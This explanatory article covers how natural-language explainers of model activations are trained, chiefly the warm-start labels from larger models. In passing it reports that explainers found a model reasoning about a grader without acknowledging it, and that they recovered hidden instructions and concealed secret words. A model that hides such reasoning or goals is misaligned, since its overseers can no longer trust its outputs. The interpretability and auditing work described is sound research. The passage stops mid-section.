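# Training natural-language explainers of model activations with labels from a larger model

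## What an activation explainer is and why it needs starting labels

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model passes the tokens through a stack of layers, and at each layer every token position has its own vector, or list of numbers, called an activation. These vectors usually contain several thousand numbers, according to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an introduction to methods for reading them. A mechanism called attention moves information between positions, so the activation at one word can also contain information from earlier words.

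An activation explainer is a language model that takes one activation from another model, the target model, and describes in plain English what the activation encodes. The target model's weights stay frozen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the target model, Claude Opus 4.6, had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explainer's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit", a word that belongs at the end of the next line.

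Anyone can read a model's input and output, so an explainer is useful for revealing what appears in neither. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that developers now commonly use explainers to audit models before release. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, researchers used them to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although the prompt did not mention grading and the output did not acknowledge this reasoning.

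The method is recent. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture, which they called a Consistency Lens, in 2023, according to the acknowledgements in the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Two working versions, developed independently, followed in 2026. In March, Slava Chalnev posted *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, an interim report on experiments with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In May, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which applied the method to much larger models and introduced the name natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues learned of Chalnev's work while preparing their manuscript.

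### The explainer and the reconstructor

Researchers cannot score an explainer's output directly, because they have no correct description to compare it with. An NLA therefore has a second part, the reconstructor, which receives only the explanation and has to produce the original activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) places this design in the older tradition of autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their own input after converting it into a restricted internal code. The restriction forces the code, which in an NLA is English text, to be a concise description of the data.

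Both parts begin as copies of the target model. In the version by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the explainer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with one placeholder token in the vector's position. A model normally converts each token into an embedding, the vector that represents that token at the input to the first layer. Here the software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The explainer then generates text as usual, usually four or five short snippets.

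The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. Its input is the explanation, placed inside another fixed prompt. A learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) turns the reconstructor's internal state at the last token into a predicted activation. Since the prompt never changes, anything the reconstructor gets right beyond what all activations have in common must come from the explanation. In the papers on NLAs, the explainer is called an activation verbalizer (AV) and the reconstructor an activation reconstructor (AR).

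### The pipeline

Researchers first collect activations by running a large body of text through the target model and saving the vector at a chosen layer and position. For the Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer about two-thirds of the way through. For the first phase of training, they cut text snippets off at random points and kept the activation at the last remaining token.

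A labelling model, usually larger than the target model, then receives the same snippet up to the same token, but not the activation, and writes a description of the text. In the Anthropic work, this model was Claude Opus 4.5. Each description becomes the label for the activation from that token, forming a training pair.

The explainer and the reconstructor are then trained on these pairs with supervised fine-tuning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model's weights to make the desired output for each input more probable, token by token. The explainer learns to predict the label from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the label. Because the reconstructor's output is a vector, its training instead reduces the distance between the predicted and the actual activation. This phase is called the warm start.

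After the warm start, the explainer is trained by reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the labels. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs without a desired output to match, each one receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring outputs more probable. Here, the explainer generates descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each one, and a smaller error earns a higher reward. The reconstructor keeps learning at the same time by ordinary regression on the new descriptions. The explainer needs reinforcement learning because its weights affect the error only through the words it samples. A penalty keeps its writing style close to what it was after the warm start.

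The last stage is testing. Training minimises reconstruction error, so a low error is weak evidence that the text means what a reader takes it to mean. Bazzani and Mossing therefore tested their explainers on tasks with known answers, such as identifying the native language of an essay's writer.

### Measuring reconstruction

Papers on NLAs mostly report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. Let h be an activation, ĥ the reconstructor's output for it and h̄ the mean activation over the whole evaluation set. Writing E for the average over activations and ‖·‖² for squared distance, the definition is:

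FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The denominator is the error of a system that always outputs the mean. That system scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Suppose the denominator, the baseline variance, is 0.50. If the mean squared error after the warm start is 0.32, the FVE is 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36. If reinforcement learning lowers the error to 0.15, the FVE rises to 0.70. Both scores are within the ranges Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically obtained, which were 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 in their finished NLAs. The FVE can also be negative. An error of 0.60 would give −0.20, and *Exploring Generalization in NLAs*, a LessWrong post, explains that such values mean the reconstructions are less accurate than predicting the mean.

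Some papers instead report cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so a cosine of 0.80, about what Chalnev reached, gives a squared distance of 0.40. The FVE also depends on the baseline variance. It would be 0.20 if that variance is 0.50, and 0.50 if it is 0.80. A high cosine is easy to reach when all activations point in roughly the same direction. Comparing one explainer's cosine with another's FVE therefore doesn't show which explainer is better.

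Both measures compare vectors with vectors. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction therefore shows only that the explanation contains enough information to recover the activation. The explanation can do this and still describe the activation incorrectly.

### Three questions about an explanation

Researchers can test whether an explainer's text depends on the activation by giving the explainer a different activation, or an average one, and checking whether the text changes accordingly. If the text stays the same, it reflects only what the explainer tends to write regardless of its input.

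Anyone who has the input, the passage that the target model was processing, can check whether a description is true of it. A description can depend on the activation and still be false of the input. Chalnev applied an explainer to a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob. At the token "She", the description had Sarah giving away marbles. The explainer had access to the problem only through the activation, so the female character, the giving and the counted objects almost certainly came from there, but the name and the marbles are false. Researchers use "confabulation" for a claim that the input contradicts or does not support. In another example, from *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, an explanation attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it.

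The activation at "She" may have encoded nothing more definite than a female giver and some small countable things, and the explainer may have filled the gaps with a common name and a common toy. In that case, the marbles would not strictly be a misreading. One description can thus mix claims with quite different support. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, and does not judge the explanation as a whole.

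Establishing that an explanation describes what the target model computes is harder than establishing that it is true of the input. Suppose the target model is processing "17 + 25 =" and the explanation states that the answer is 42. The statement is correct, and it depends on the activation if the explainer recovered the two numbers from it. But the target model may not have added them by that layer, and the explainer may have done so instead. Chalnev raises this concern about intermediate results in mathematics, since a reader can't tell from the description alone whether the explainer found a result in the activation or worked it out.

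Bazzani and Mossing make the same distinction between two similar tests. In both, the target model processes about 30 multiple-choice questions in which a small square marks one option. In the earlier test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check whether explanations correctly report that the square marks right or wrong answers, which is a fact about the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing put the square on a wrong option in the final question only, select cases where the model answers wrongly, and check whether the explanation reveals that the square caused the error. That depends on how the model would have behaved without the square, which they establish by removing it and running the model again.

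Evidence about computation generally requires an intervention of this kind. In the couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation so that everything about the rabbit rhyme pointed to "mouse" instead. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the target model's activation. When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit", and about half of the attempts produced the new rhyme. The explanation had therefore captured something that affected the output, but how much more this shows is disputed. Šekrst and Geld discuss a companion experiment in which editing the explanation to turn a reward for even numbers into a penalty shifted the model's answers. They accept that the state is causally linked to the choice, but argue that it could be a representation of the instructions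 or a disposition towards some output rather than a belief about rewards.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) similarly distinguishes truths about the input, truths determined by the hidden state, and truths about the whole process, such as what a model plans or intends. Only truths about the input can be checked without already knowing what the model represents, but they are the least useful to someone overseeing a model, who can read the transcript anyway. An explainer is worthwhile for claims that the transcript leaves open, and there are no known correct answers to check those claims against.

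### Why training starts from labels

The lack of known correct descriptions makes explainers hard to train as well as to test. A captioning model can learn from many photographs that people have captioned, but nobody can look at the several thousand numbers in an activation and write down what they encode. Chalnev names the lack of any dataset of activations with descriptions as the main obstacle.

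Earlier researchers avoided this problem by narrowing the task. They trained activation oracles, which are models that answer specific questions about an activation, on questions whose answers are already known from the surrounding text, such as an instruction at the start of a conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that this limits training to facts researchers can obtain in some other way. Training on reconstruction removes that limit, because every activation serves as its own target and the supply of activations is practically unlimited.

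Reconstruction is a poor objective to start training with. The explainer starts as a copy of the target model, which has only ever received token embeddings as input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the untrained copy an activation from a later layer instead, it produced nonsense and training was unstable. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model already sometimes produces. If every candidate description is unrelated to the activation, the differences in reward are close to noise, and the reconstructor has no pattern in the texts to learn from. The reward also doesn't require readable English. In some early runs without a warm start, reconstruction kept improving while the text became garbled.

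Labels help with both difficulties. They give the explainer a rough initial ability to turn a vector into relevant words, and they start it off in readable prose. They do this even though they are not correct descriptions of activations. A competent labelling model will get most facts about the passage right, but its label is connected to the activation only because both come from the same passage. Anything in the label about the target model's computation is a guess, which the labelling model is prompted to make.

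The guess can include information that the activation lacks. For example, a large labelling model might recognise the source of an unattributed quotation when a small target model does not. Fine-tuning on many labels that name such sources would teach the explainer to name sources whether or not the activation supports them. The guess can also miss information that the activation contains, because no ordinary summary would mention it. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for the native language of essay writers, the period of old books and the age group of bloggers, using 32 phrasings of the question. Under almost every phrasing, the model was more accurate when given explanations of its own activations than when given the text itself. Reinforcement learning can correct either kind of error, but only where the correction makes the activation easier to rebuild.

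## How a larger model writes the labels

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start from a corpus in which about 95% of the text resembles pretraining data, the general text a model first learns to predict tokens from. The rest comes from transcripts used in the later training of earlier Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 writes the labels from snippets of this corpus, each cut off at a random token, sometimes mid-word.

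The larger model writes each label without using the target model's activation, so the same label can be used to train explainers for several target models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used identical training data for the explainers of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The labels therefore can't reflect differences between these models, such as Opus 4.6 recognising an allusion that Haiku 3.5 misses.

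The labelling model doesn't have to be larger than the target. Opus 4.5 labelled data for the two Haiku models, which are in a smaller class, but also for Opus 4.6, its successor. Labelling mainly requires reading carefully and following a long instruction.

### The prompt and an example

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain to Opus that a language model has to predict what comes after the snippet. They ask for the four or five features that matter most for this prediction, in order of importance, rather than simply for a summary. They tell Opus to concentrate on what the model must be "thinking about" at the point where the text stops.

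A feature can be anything that narrows down the continuation. The prompt lists ten types as inspiration, including grammar (a parenthesis that is still open), unfinished content (a list introduced as having three items, with only two so far), genre, register, the progress of an argument and the writer's degree of certainty. Opus may quote from the snippet, and may write "often" or "typically" where the continuation is uncertain. It should not mention that the text is incomplete, because a model predicting the next token always has only the text so far.

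The last feature must describe the very end of the snippet, including its role in the sentence and what must follow it. This requirement ties the label to one position. Without it, two activations from neighbouring words would get almost the same label, and the explainer could do fairly well by naming the topic.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt deliberately "leads the witness" by asking Opus to imagine a hypothetical model's processing. They wanted the explainer to begin reinforcement learning already writing roughly the kind of text it would later need. They accept that this introduces unknown biases into the explanations, and they did not study these biases carefully.

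The example in their paper is a passage about a purge at the Korean court in 1519. It breaks off while introducing a cabinet meeting that "is described in detail in the Annals of the Jos", partway through the word "Joseon". Opus's label has five features, which amount to the following:

1. The name of the dynasty has to be completed, since the full title has already appeared twice.
2. The narrative has moved from the arrests of 15 November 1519 to a meeting on the next day, so further political events should follow in sequence.
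3. The style is that of a formal chronicle, with detailed titles and third-person narration.
4. Two earlier section headings are quotations, so the account of the meeting will probably include quoted speech.
5. The sentence has stopped inside a proper noun, which must be completed before anything else can follow.

Opus followed the instructions only loosely. The prompt specifies 5 to 15 words per feature, but these features have 20 to 37 words each. The limit for the whole label is 150 to 200 words, although five features of 15 words would total only 75. The fifth feature mentions the truncation, which Opus was supposed to leave out. The first feature quotes "Annals of the Joseon", although the snippet stops at "Jos". The completion of the name also appears twice, probably because it is both the most important feature and the one that the rule about the ending requires.

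Most of the features combine an observation about the passage with a prediction, and an attentive human reader could have made both. The label describes the passage, though it reads like an account of what a model keeps track of. Šekrst and Geld call the labels summaries of the preceding text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observe that the style of Opus's labels persists in the explainer's output after reinforcement learning. In their couplet experiment, for instance, the last snippet of the explanation begins with "Final token" and describes what the line break sets up. A more obvious case comes from *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, in which the Hugging Face user AlexWortega describes a small reproduction that reuses the code Anthropic released for generating labels. Even after reinforcement learning, some of the reproduction's explanations open with "Immediate semantic expectations"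 or "Syntactic/structural constraints", which are names of feature types in Anthropic's labelling prompt.

An explanation organised around the next token is weak evidence that the target model organises its activations that way, because the explainer would probably have used the same headings for any target.

### What the explainer cannot see

Opus writes each label from the whole snippet, while the explainer has to produce the same words from a single activation vector. Some of the label's content should be in that vector. At "Jos", for example, the target model has to predict the rest of the dynasty's name, so the activation very probably encodes the name, and probably the topic and genre too.

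The date of the arrests and the exact wording of the two headings are less likely to be in the activation. A language model doesn't need to copy such details into every later activation, because attention lets it retrieve them from their original position when a later word depends on them.

Supervised fine-tuning treats all of this content alike. For an activation h and its label s, it minimises the average of −log p(s | h), where p(s | h) is the probability that the explainer assigns to the label. The average is lowest when the explainer's probabilities match how often each label occurs among activations it can't distinguish.

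Suppose 100 snippets about Korean court politics have activations that look the same to the explainer, and 60 of their labels each mention a different year. The explainer then minimises its loss by mentioning a year in 60% of its explanations, chosen at random from those 60. A year it names will match the snippet's own label only about once in 100 times. Writing "in some year" instead would increase the loss, because none of the labels contain those words, so training favours guessing a year over leaving it unspecified.

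The labels also set a misleading example of when to hedge. Opus is given the passage but not its continuation, so its labels may hedge about the continuation but don't need to hedge about the passage. The explainer has to infer both. Because the prompt invites quotations, the explainer also learns to present some of its guesses as quotations.

Explanations do contain errors of this kind. Given an activation from a text about Korean historical records, an explainer trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the text as referring to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", the Korean title of the Annals. The explanation had the right subject, but the text did not mention that source.

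*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a stranger example. The input gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but the names it suggested were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The activation may have encoded the type of information and some of the spelling, and the explainer may have invented the rest.

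These explainers had also been through reinforcement learning, so the examples alone don't show where the guessing came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during reinforcement learning, which makes them doubt that it directly encourages confabulation. That makes the warm start a more likely source. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training method on three open models, unsupported claims became more common during reinforcement learning, so the labels can't be the whole cause in those models.

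So the evidence suggests that training on the labels teaches explainers to guess, but it doesn't test this directly. A direct test would compare the explainer with one trained on labels stripped of every detail that the activation lacks, but nobody knows which details those are. A cruder test would be to have the labelling model leave out names, dates and quotations. Experiments that add irrelevant or false statements to the labels instead measure how much of a bad label survives reinforcement learning.

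The mismatch can arise whenever the training signal comes from the source text. Lek and colleagues consider using the text to penalise unsupported claims during reinforcement learning, but argue that this would bias explanations away from what can be extracted from the activation alone.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model labels each text by writing two question-answer pairs, one about the gist and one about a concrete detail. The instructions require answers that the text supports, but the quality control catches only missing or malformed entries, not unsupported answers. Even if the answer about the detail is accurate, the activation may not contain that detail.

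Giving the explainer more of the target's internal state should narrow the gap. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that receives activations from 28 layers at the same position. They used the same labelling pipeline, so the labels are unchanged, but the explainer has more information to base them on. This helps only with details that some layer encodes at that position.

### Length, kind of text and number of labels

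Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released explainers for open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, listed in the Hugging Face collection *NLA Models*. The labelling prompt in the released code is shorter than the one for the Claude models. According to AlexWortega, it asks for two or three features in about 80 words. Bazzani and Mossing also used labels with two or three features each, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for activations from Qwen3-8B.

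A longer label can describe more of what an activation encodes, which gives the reconstructor more information. But training on longer labels makes the explainer write longer explanations, which take more compute to generate. The explainers for the Claude models generate about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing limited explanations to 150 tokens. Shorter labels also leave less room for details that the activation may not contain. The two projects differ in too many other ways for their results to show which length is better.

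*NLA warmstart data (Qwen3-8B, layer 24)*, a dataset on Hugging Face, contains two quite different label designs. In one, a label consists of eight bullet points, and the vectors that the reconstructor produces from the individual bullets have to add up to the activation. This shows how much each bullet contributes.

The other design has four fixed parts: the context, the persona the model has adopted, information about the user, and the model's goal. An auditor would want to know all four. But a fixed scheme requires a statement of the model's goal at every activation, even when the conversation doesn't reveal one.

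This problem is one reason to prefer raw text to chat. When a model continues a web page, Opus has no assistant's motives to speculate about. In a chat transcript, Opus would have to guess what the assistant wants or suspects, and the explainer would learn to repeat those guesses. Auditors care most about claims of this kind, which are also the hardest for them to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used mainly raw text for the warm start and hoped that the remaining biases would be more benign.

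If an explanation later mentions that the target suspects a test, this choice makes it less likely that the explainer copied the idea from a label. Copying is still possible, since a small part of the corpus was conversational.

However, the models that people audit mostly work in conversations, so an explainer trained on web pages has to generalise to them. Reinforcement learning can make up for some of this, because it needs no labels and so doesn't risk importing the labelling model's ideas about assistants. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues drew half of the activations in that phase from chat for the open models, but did not increase the share of chat for the Claude models. In the Hugging Face dataset, conversations make up about half of the sources for the eight-bullet labels and all of those for the four-part labels.

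The number of labels varies widely. Bazzani and Mossing took five positions from each of 100,000 web documents, or 500,000 in all. The Hugging Face dataset has 131,312 eight-bullet labels and 249,746 four-part labels for training explainers. AlexWortega took five positions from each of 9,000 documents. This produced about 44,600 pairs, and AlexWortega divided them equally between the explainer and the reconstructor.

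Taking five positions from one document saves computation because the target model produces all the activations in a single pass. But the labels will overlap, so they add less variety than labels from five separate documents.

AlexWortega paid about $22, or roughly a twentieth of a cent each, for labels from DeepSeek V3, an open model. At this price, 500,000 labels would cost about $250, although Bazzani and Mossing used a more expensive labelling model. Reinforcement learning needs far more resources. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 16 H100 processors for a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours.

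AlexWortega's results also give some idea of what too few labels do. The reproduction measured the FVE twice, once with the reconstructor reading the original labels and once with it reading the explainer's own text:

| Warm start | Reconstruction from the labels | Reconstruction from the explainer's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 documents, labels by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.363 | 0.053 |
| 9,000 documents, labels by DeepSeek V3 | 0.464 | 0.353 |

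In the smaller run, the labels contained a fair amount of information about the activations, and the reconstructor could use it, but the explainer had learned hardly any of it. Learning to read a vector therefore seems to take more examples than learning to read a label, probably because both models start out able to read English but have never received an activation as an input token. But the labelling model and the number of documents both changed between runs, and the evaluation used only 200 samples, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from having more labels.

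### Labels that use evidence from inside the target

If the labelling model sees only the text, its labels can at best describe the text accurately. In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao tried to get labels that describe what the target model computes by also giving the labelling model measurements of the target's internal state.

Hao calls the resulting system a natural language transcoder. Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. The difference between this vector after a stack of layers and before it is therefore the sum of everything those layers added:

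Δ = h_after − h_before

The transcoder's explainer receives Δ instead of an ordinary activation, and its reconstructor predicts Δ from the explanation. In a first experiment, Hao took the difference across all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model whose vectors have 896 numbers. Hao built both the explainer and the reconstructor from the same model.

The measurements come from a technique known as the logit lens. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix, the unembedding, to get a score or logit for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from elsewhere in the model, which gives a rough indication of the tokens that the vector favours. Hao applied it to the vectors before and after the stack and gave the labelling model:

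- the text up to the position in question
- the highest-scoring tokens before and after the stack
- the tokens whose logits rose or fell the most
- the change in entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over different tokens
- the change in the margin between the top token and the runner-up

The labelling model then wrote two or three short points about what the target had strengthened, which ambiguity it had resolved and what next-token behaviour it had prepared for. The points also covered what the target had suppressed, where the measurements supported this.

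This removes some of the guesswork in Anthropic's procedure, where Opus has to infer which tokens a model would predict. Hao's labelling model has access to the target's actual predictions. Information about which logits rose or fell can also largely be recovered from Δ, unlike a historical detail such as the date of a Korean purge.

The measurements still contain little information about how the target reached its prediction. The stack covers the whole model, so the vector before it contains only the embedding of the current token, and the vector after it yields the model's ordinary output. The labelling model receives nothing from the layers in between, so a point such as "which ambiguity it resolved" is an interpretation of inputs and outputs. Applying the same method to a few middle layers would give more specific evidence about intermediate steps, but the logit lens is less reliable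 for vectors that the model has not finished processing.

Hao evaluated the transcoder on 5,000 held-out examples. The FVE was 0.119 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.503 after reinforcement learning. The cosine similarity between Δ and its reconstruction was already 0.667 after supervised fine-tuning, so the vectors must have shared much of their direction.

Hao also measured how often the target's most probable next token stayed the same when predicted from the reconstructed vector. It did in 11.9% of cases after fine-tuning and in 29.5% after reinforcement learning. An explanation can therefore account for half the variance and still lose the information that determines the next token.

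Hao also audited 100 of the explanations, checking whether the described next-token behaviour was plausible in context and whether each explanation correctly identified the tokens the model had promoted or suppressed.

| | Token claims correct | Token claims incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible in context | 20 | 28 |
| Not plausible in context | 28 | 24 |

The token claims were correct in 48 of the 100 explanations, but only 20 explanations were both plausible and correct about the tokens. Among the plausible explanations, 42% were correct about the tokens, compared with 54% of the implausible ones. The sample is too small for that difference to mean much, but the results don't support the idea that plausible explanations are more likely to be accurate. This is a problem for anyone who judges an explainer by reading its output.

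The transcoder did best where the text left few options, for example when "ranks" had to continue with "of", or when a number in a list of pizza sizes had to continue with "inch". It also did well on transitions between sections and on topics that came up repeatedly in the text. It often failed on names, dates and unfinished words. Typically it gave the wrong date where a date was due, or got the general field right but the entity wrong. In other cases it described a token as promoted by the model when the token's logit had fallen, apparently because the token was still among the top candidates at the end.

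Hao attributes part of this to the explainer's lack of context. Different passages can produce similar values of Δ, so the explainer may be able to determine that a noun comes next but not which one. The labelling model had the passage and could name the noun. Measurements from inside the target thus give the labelling model better information, but its labels can still contain details from the text that the explainer cannot recover.

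Hao reports one run with the additional measurements and no matching run with labels written from the text alone, so the effect of the measurements on the labels is unknown. The target model was also tiny, and the explainer, which was a copy of it, may have been too weak for the task. Hao plans to repeat the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

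## Other sources of starting labels

Researchers have trained explainers not only to describe the passage but also to answer questions about hidden instructions, reproduce the words just before an activation, and describe single directions in activation space. The labels for these other tasks involve less guesswork than Anthropic's summaries, but most of them train the explainer for a narrower task.

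### Questions with known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (*LatentQA*, 2024) dealt with the lack of descriptions by deciding in advance what an activation should encode. They put an instruction before an ordinary request, for example telling the target model to act as a pirate before asking it what colour the sky is. The activations at the words of the request should then contain something about pirates, and the question "How will the assistant speak?" has a known answer. The explainer receives the activations and the question, and learns to give that answer.

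In the conference version of the paper, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) had OpenAI's o1-preview write the data. The model produced several thousand instructions, expanded each one into a dialogue, and then wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. The questions cover what the instruction was and what follows from it, such as what goal an assistant playing a pirate would have. The dataset has 16,732 entries, of which 4,670 are about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information supplied in the prompt.

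A capable model therefore writes these labels too. But it is given the instruction that is supposed to have shaped the conversation, whereas Opus has to infer from a passage what a model reading it might be tracking. The answers are correct as long as the target follows the instruction. Pan and colleagues found that it didn't always do so, so they made some instructions more emphatic and had a more capable model write some of the dialogues in full. In those dialogues the target only reads another model's pirate talk, and its activations may differ from those of a model playing the pirate itself.

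An explainer could also get the answers right by a shortcut. If it receives the activations at the words "Imagine you are a pirate", it only has to read off the last word. For part of the training, Pan and colleagues therefore supplied only the activations from the request that followed, which contain some information about the instruction because attention carries it forward. In early experiments with a more naively built dataset, the explainer often failed to generalise.

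One test used 25 famous scientists, none of whom appeared in the training data. A hidden instruction told the target, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to pretend to be one of them. The explainer received only activations from the user's messages and had to name the assistant's most famous discovery, and GPT-4 then picked a scientist from that answer. This method was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 reading the visible dialogue. The comparison isn't quite even, because the activations came from a model that had read the hidden instruction and GPT-4 had not. Still, the explainer extracted the instruction's content, which is what an auditor looking for a hidden instruction would want.

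The dataset covers only three kinds of instruction, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, names generalisation as one of the method's technical challenges. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to improve it by adding other tasks. They trained on about a million examples:

- 64,000 came from the LatentQA data.
- 336,000 came from seven datasets of yes/no questions, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true.
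- 600,000 required the explainer to predict text close to the activation.

The answers to the yes/no questions come from existing annotations, and those for the prediction task come from the text itself. Only the smallest part of the mixture depends on a labelling model.

The added tasks helped, as the full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of target model and evaluation. Some of the improvement came from having more examples, so Karvonen and colleagues also compared two mixtures of 400,000 examples each on Qwen3-8B. The mixture with 60% text prediction did better on most evaluations than the one with none, so variety seems to help even with the same amount of data.

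The resulting explainers could report some information that was not in the input. In one evaluation, the targets were copies of Gemma-2-9B-IT that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever using it. The explainer named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. A labelling model summarising the prompt would not have had access to the word. Across three such secret-keeping evaluations, an explainer trained on the LatentQA data alone performed about as well as the best earlier internal methods.

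A score of 21% also means most of the answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues write that their explainers often answer even when confidence is low, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. A reader who doesn't already know the secret word can't tell which answers are correct.

### The preceding text as the label

The text-prediction task, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call PastLens, can also serve as a training method by itself. The explainer receives an activation from ordinary text and learns to reproduce the preceding N tokens, where N is a random number from 1 to 50. Karvonen and colleagues used a similar task, but for the open models they also had the explainer predict the tokens after the activation.

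PastLens needs no labelling model, so the number of examples is limited only by the supply of text and the compute available to run the target model on it. The labels can't misdescribe the passage, because they are part of it. But the activation is no more likely to contain the exact wording from 40 tokens back than to contain the dates in Anthropic's summaries, so PastLens also trains the explainer to guess.

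This training teaches an explainer to turn an unfamiliar vector into words related to its context, but not to describe anything. A summary might identify a passage as a formal chronicle, but a PastLens label only continues the chronicle.

An explainer with this training may also keep recovering text when a user wants something else. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* examines the Qwen3 explainers that Karvonen and colleagues released. Many of their apparent successes were text inversion, in which the explainer works out the words near the activation and paraphrases them. The paper attributes this to the large share of token prediction in the training data. The explainers' answers were also often too vague to be proved wrong, and when asked for specifics, the explainers confidently made things up.

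Karvonen and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. An explainer given activations from a whole passage can reconstruct the passage and answer a yes/no question from the text, so they used a single activation in two-thirds of the classification examples.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes two further rules for building the data. The first is solvability, which the researchers pursued by training on text that the target model had written. The second is targetedness, which means avoiding tasks that an explainer can solve by text inversion. The new explainers gave less vague answers and made things up somewhat less often. In a LessWrong post of the same name, the researchers call the capability gains marginal but the usability improvements substantial. They also gave the explainers activations from more layers and changed how the activations enter the model, so the improvements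 can't all be attributed to better labels.

### Descriptions of single features

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe individual neurons in the smaller GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 passages on which a neuron was highly active and asked it what the passages had in common. To score a description, they used a simulator, a language model that predicts the neuron's activity at each token from the description alone, and measured how well its predictions correlated with the real activity.

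In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, trained dedicated models for this work, and Paulo and colleagues scaled it up to millions of features. A feature here is a direction in activation space, usually one found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large set of such directions. For a feature v and an activation h, the feature's strength is the inner product:

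a = ⟨h, v⟩

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses as training labels the descriptions that these researchers produced as an end product. Its explainer receives the vector v in place of a token embedding and learns to write the matching description.

Such a label describes what many passages have in common, so it shouldn't contain the date or exact wording of any single passage. It also depends on evidence from inside the target, whose activity determines which passages the labelling model reads. But an activation usually contains many features at once, so an explainer trained on isolated features has to generalise to describe a whole activation.

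Li and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B as the target. Its sparse autoencoders have about 131,000 features per layer, with descriptions available on the public website Neuronpedia. They trained several explainers on the same labels and tested them on 1,550 features left out of training. A language model judged how similar each new description was to the existing one, and a simulator scored it by correlation. For full activations and for differences between two activations, there are no existing descriptions, so Li and colleagues used only the simulator. All scores are multiplied by 100:

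| Explainer | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Full activations | Activation differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
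| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The figures for the target itself and for the 70B model both come from LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. (Full fine-tuning of the 8B model gave nearly the same scores.)

### Whether a larger explainer does better

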